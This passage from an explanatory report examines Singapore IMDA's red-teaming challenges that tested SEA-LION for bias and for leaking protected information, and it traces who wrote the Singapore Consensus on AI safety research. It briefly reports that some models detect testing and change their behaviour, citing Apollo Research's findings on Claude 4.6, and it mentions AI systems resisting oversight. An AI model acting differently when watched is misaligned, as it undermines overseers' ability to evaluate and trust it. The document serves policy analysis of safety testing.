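- Testers asked ordinary questions, without trying to hack the model, and flagged biased answers. They earned more points for finding bias in fewer prompts and did not know which model they were using.
- Trained annotators decided whether each flagged answer was harmful.
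- IMDA and Humane Intelligence looked for patterns in the confirmed cases.

One tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave them Chinese, Indian and Malay names respectively. The tester flagged the answer because the names matched racial stereotypes, although the prompt had not mentioned race.

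At the event in Singapore, annotators confirmed 408 of 829 flagged answers in English (49%) and 927 of 1,380 in regional languages (67%). These percentages do not measure how often the models gave biased answers, because they exclude answers that testers did not flag. IMDA treats the difference between languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but notes that the testers' language skills may explain part of it.

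IMDA's analysis combines the results for all four models, so it does not show how SEA-LION performed on its own. Separate results would not have allowed a fair ranking either, because testers gave the models different prompts. IMDA also lists the SEA-LION version as a "base" model, which usually means that its developer has not trained it to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. If the label is correct, SEA-LION was at a disadvantage against models with that training, such as Claude.

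IMDA also acknowledges that some prompts pushed the model into choosing between two groups, and that annotators disagreed about what counted as harmful. The strength of the exercise was the testers' local knowledge. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which uses the exercise as a case study, argues that public red teaming can draw on people who understand the norms and values of the places where companies deploy AI.

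### The 2026 challenge

IMDA held a second challenge in January 2026 with Terra Systems, a technology and cybersecurity company. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make simulated AI applications reveal protected information. Each tester worked on seven applications in English and the same seven in a regional language.

AISG again supplied a model and acted as Singapore's partner institute, responsible for nominating the country's five testers. The applications ran on either SEA-LION or Google's Gemma 3, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026). Attacks succeeded more often in regional languages than in English in three of IMDA's four attack categories, and less often in the fourth. IMDA concluded that developers cannot rely on English-language safeguards alone.

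The overall success rates again combine the models. AISG built this version of SEA-LION on Gemma, so comparing the two on the same tasks in the same language could have shown whether AISG's training made Gemma better or worse at protecting information.

In the report, IMDA cites SEA-SafeguardBench on gaps in multilingual safety and refers developers to SEA-Guard for further recommendations. This is the clearest documented case of IMDA using AISG-linked research in its safety advice. IMDA decided how to use the research, which came from the people who build SEA-LION.

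### When IMDA supports a model and also tests it

IMDA describes itself as having "three concurrent hats": it develops the digital economy, regulates it and works to include people who might be left behind. It argues that combining these roles helps it promote safe technology. In SEA-LION's case, IMDA is a partner in the programme that develops the model and has organised two exercises that tested it. It also supported a regional contest for developers building applications with SEA-LION, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*.

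The *Global Index on Responsible AI* treats this combination as a strength, describing Singapore's investment in local models and its testing across languages as "comprehensive efforts". The arrangement also gives IMDA easy access to the model and lets AISG use the testers' findings to improve it.

It also means that neither exercise was an independent assessment of SEA-LION. IMDA had an interest in the model's success, and staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers in 2024. AISG helped choose some of the testers. Hiding the models' names from testers reduced the risk of favouritism, and there is no evidence that IMDA treated SEA-LION differently, but readers cannot check this from the combined results. IMDA could address this by publishing results for each model on the same prompts, or by asking a tester with no stake in SEA-LION to repeat the work.

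## Who produced the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research

The Singapore Consensus is a report on the technical problems that AI safety researchers should work on first. An international group of scientists, company staff and officials wrote it in 2025 and updated it in 2026. IMDA organised the 2025 meeting, and its staff helped write both editions. AISG had no stated role as an organisation, though several of its senior people took part.

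### The first Singapore Conference on AI, in 2023

The report came out of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), a flagship event of the digital ministry, MDDI. The ministry, then under an earlier name, and the Smart Nation Group organised the first conference in December 2023 with the Topos Institute, a research non-profit, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2023*. Over three days, 42 delegates used discussion and indicative votes to cut a list of 170 questions about AI to 12. The delegates set out the assumptions behind each question, its exact meaning and the signs that would show progress, according to Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024). The subjects ranged from safety evaluation to education.

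AISG was present at the event but did not run it. The conference directors came from Topos and the government, and one of them headed the National AI Office. *Our brain trust of AI Experts* (Singapore Conference on AI) lists Ho Teck Hua, AISG's founding executive chairman, as a delegate. Bryan Low, AISG's director of AI research, served as a "sherpa", which usually means someone who prepares or guides discussions. *Participants of SCAI 2023* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2023) lists Low under NUS.

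### Writing the 2025 report

The second conference, on 26 April 2025, dealt only with AI safety. IMDA organised it with MDDI's support, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*, and more than 100 people from 11 countries attended.

A planning committee of eight academics prepared a draft. Five worked in North America, including Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Two came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one, Luke Ong, from NTU. The committee combined existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI safety institute, with the International AI Safety Report that Bengio chairs. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers sent the draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comment.

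Two of the five writing coordinators, Lee Wan Sie and Vanessa Wilfred, were IMDA officials. The other Singapore bodies appear further down, among the individual contributors:

- William Tjhi of AISG, whose job there was applied research for foundation models
- Lam Kwok Yan of the Singapore AISI
- Shameek Kundu of the AI Verify Foundation

They had the same status as contributors from OpenAI or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All contributors gave their views "in their individual capacities", so Tjhi's name on the list did not commit AISG to the priorities.

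### What the 2025 report covers

Song and colleagues divide technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** means measuring how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes benchmarks, forecasts of AI's effects on society, tests for dangerous abilities and secure ways for outside auditors to examine a model.
- **Development** means building systems that people can trust. Researchers specify what a system should do, design it to do that and verify that it does.
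- **Control** means monitoring a system after release and intervening when necessary. In 2025 this area also included tracking AI across the wider economy and helping society adapt.

The areas depend on each other. For example, researchers might find in a risk assessment that a model can substantially help criminals carry out cyberattacks. If the risk crosses an agreed threshold, the developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model.

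The report covers only general-purpose AI, such as language models and agents, and excludes policy research. Song and colleagues call technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for safety. They argue that rivals can share some technical safety work, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information, because an accident anywhere hurts everyone. Leaving out policy probably made it easier for American and Chinese contributors to sign the same document.

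### The 2026 edition

In January 2026, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said officials were still assessing whether a second meeting was needed and what would make it useful (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, 2026). The meeting took place on 18 and 19 May, and the new report, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, followed in July.

IMDA had a larger role this time. Lee Wan Sie sat on the 14-member steering committee, and two other IMDA officials were among the seven writing coordinators. Four of the seven people in the secretariat also came from IMDA, and the other three came from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In all, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten people from IMDA and one from AISG, Leslie Teo, who leads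 its AI products.

The 2026 contributor list does not include Lam or Kundu, and it lists no one under the Singapore AISI or the AI Verify Foundation. This is only weak evidence that the institute became less involved, since IMDA staff handle the institute's policy work and its website carries both editions.

The main change in content is a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been part of control. Bengio and colleagues separated it because a growing number of incidents had shown that developers cannot prevent every harm. This research would help society detect failures and recover from them. For instance, defenders need faster ways to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, and companies that make synthetic DNA need to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Resilience matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and which developers cannot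 recall after release. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

They also warn that some models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This matters for Singapore because its voluntary approach relies heavily on testing.

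A companion report covers the management of risks from AI agents, the subject of the framework that IMDA developed for the January launch in Davos. It draws on information from AI developers and gives ten principles in three groups:

- **Design and development:** give an agent only the access it needs (least privilege), make its identity traceable and keep records that others can audit.
- **Testing and deployment:** validate the agent before release, make it resistant to attack and check that groups of agents remain stable.
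- **Operation and monitoring:** check the agent as it runs, make sure people can interrupt it, keep its behaviour understandable and maintain human oversight.

Some of these practices are well established, but methods for managing groups of agents are still at the research stage. The companion report also compares governance in the US, China, Singapore and the EU. The 2026 edition therefore comes closer to policy than the first, although its main report still excludes policy research. A summary for policymakers sorts the research priorities into seven areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and mental health.

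### AI Singapore staff listed under their universities

More people held AISG posts than the contributor lists show. Three academics listed under NUS or NTU also held senior positions in the programme.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed under IMDA | Four people, including two writing coordinators | Ten people, including a steering committee member, two writing coordinators and four secretariat staff |
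| Listed under AISG | William Tjhi, contributor | Leslie Teo, contributor |
| Listed under a university, with an AISG post | Luke Ong, planning committee; Mohan Kankanhalli and Bryan Low, contributors | Luke Ong and Mohan Kankanhalli, steering committee; Bryan Low, contributor |
| Listed under the Singapore AISI | Lam Kwok Yan, contributor | None |
| Listed under the AI Verify Foundation | Shameek Kundu, contributor | None |

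Low has the strongest evidence of holding an AISG post while working on the Consensus. The organisers' biography for the 2025 meeting, Singapore Conference on AI's *Bryan LOW* (2025), lists his AISG post as well as his university ones. Ong, AISG's chief scientist, was responsible for its fundamental research, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker*, a profile written after May 2024. Nanyang Technological University's *Speakers*, which lists Kankanhalli's post, is undated. Ong and Kankanhalli probably also held their posts when they worked on the Consensus, but their dates are less certain.

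Ong's place on the planning committee matters most because he helped prepare the draft that everyone else commented on. AISG's leaders therefore had more influence on the report than Tjhi's name alone would suggest. But Ong was one of eight committee members, and there is no evidence that AISG nominated him or approved the text. The overlap is also unsurprising, since NUS and NTU host AISG. AISG's role was advisory and came through individuals, while IMDA had an operational role as organiser, co-writer and secretariat.

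### How much agreement the word "consensus" implies

According to the Singapore Conference on AI's report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers aimed to "demonstrate substantial consensus" on which research areas are important and to give scientists and policymakers a common starting point. They call the report a "living document" that remains open to comment.

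The process could show that a varied group of experts accepted a list of topics after commenting on it, but not whether nearly everyone supported a topic or only a modest majority did. Song and colleagues do not mention a vote or explain how they settled disagreements, whereas the 2023 delegates at least held indicative votes.

The list is also long enough to cover most of technical AI safety, so the writers could include a topic without dropping someone else's. It is easier to agree that a subject deserves research than to agree on which subject should be funded first. Bengio and colleagues were more selective in 2026 and singled out misuse, open-weight models and AI systems that resist oversight as critical, but they did not publish how much support these had either.

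The best argument for calling the document a consensus is that few others on AI safety have contributors from so many competing companies and countries. The 2025 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from leading Chinese institutions, and officials from safety institutes in the UK, Japan and South Korea. In 2026, people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei joined them.

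Neither list includes anyone from a US federal agency. The only institutions on the 2025 list based in Southeast Asia, the region that SEA-LION serves, are Singapore's. The 2026 list is somewhat broader, with contributors from India's IT ministry, the UN Development Programme and a regional group, AI Safety Asia.

The choice of leaders may also have affected the content. Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, who served on both committees, are among the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. A committee with more sceptics might have given less space to loss of control. But some contributors, such as Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, came from a different tradition. Humane Intelligence is the non-profit that ran IMDA's test for cultural bias.

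Speakers at a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* argued that AI safety work pays too little attention to social and political conditions and that its leadership lacks diversity. They were criticising the field in general, but the first point also applies to the Singapore Consensus, which leaves out policy research.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. On AI-generated sexual abuse images, for example, they consider the science fairly mature and see standards and adoption as the main obstacles. A list of research priorities can do little to remove those obstacles.

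### Whether anyone has used the priorities

Governments have praised the Consensus, but there is little evidence that they have acted on it. Participants at a government roundtable in Singapore acknowledged the 2025 edition as an important document for future international discussions, according to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*. In *Strengthening global AI safety*, published on the OECD's AI policy website, IMDA representatives promoted the Consensus as a research roadmap that governments and developers could build into their own strategies. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and Singapore AI Safety Hub organised a follow-up workshop, with IMDA's support, on what was working and what was missing.

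No research funder appears to have announced grants based on the report. In her January speech, Josephine Teo mentioned the Consensus and later set out the government's plan for funding AI research, including responsible AI, but she did not connect the two. AISG announced its joint grant call, which includes alignment and safety, 11 days before the 2025 meeting, so the call could not have drawn on the finished report.

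AISG's language work fits one of the 2026 priorities, developing safety benchmarks that work across many languages. But AISG-linked researchers had already published SEA-SafeguardBench in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues cite a different paper on that point.

The government used the meeting to launch a programme to accredit AI testers, which Josephine Teo announced on the opening day in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The 2026 report was published two months later, so the programme was not a response to the published text. Contributors to the report included staff of AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, three of the five firms that the Foundation accredited in October.

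Singapore has since pursued AI safety through diplomacy. In September 2026 the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, arguing that it was too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could set safeguards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). A month later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues had named shared incident reporting as a need in every policy area they covered. Wong's proposal is the government action that most closely matches the Consensus so far, though there is no evidence that the report prompted it.
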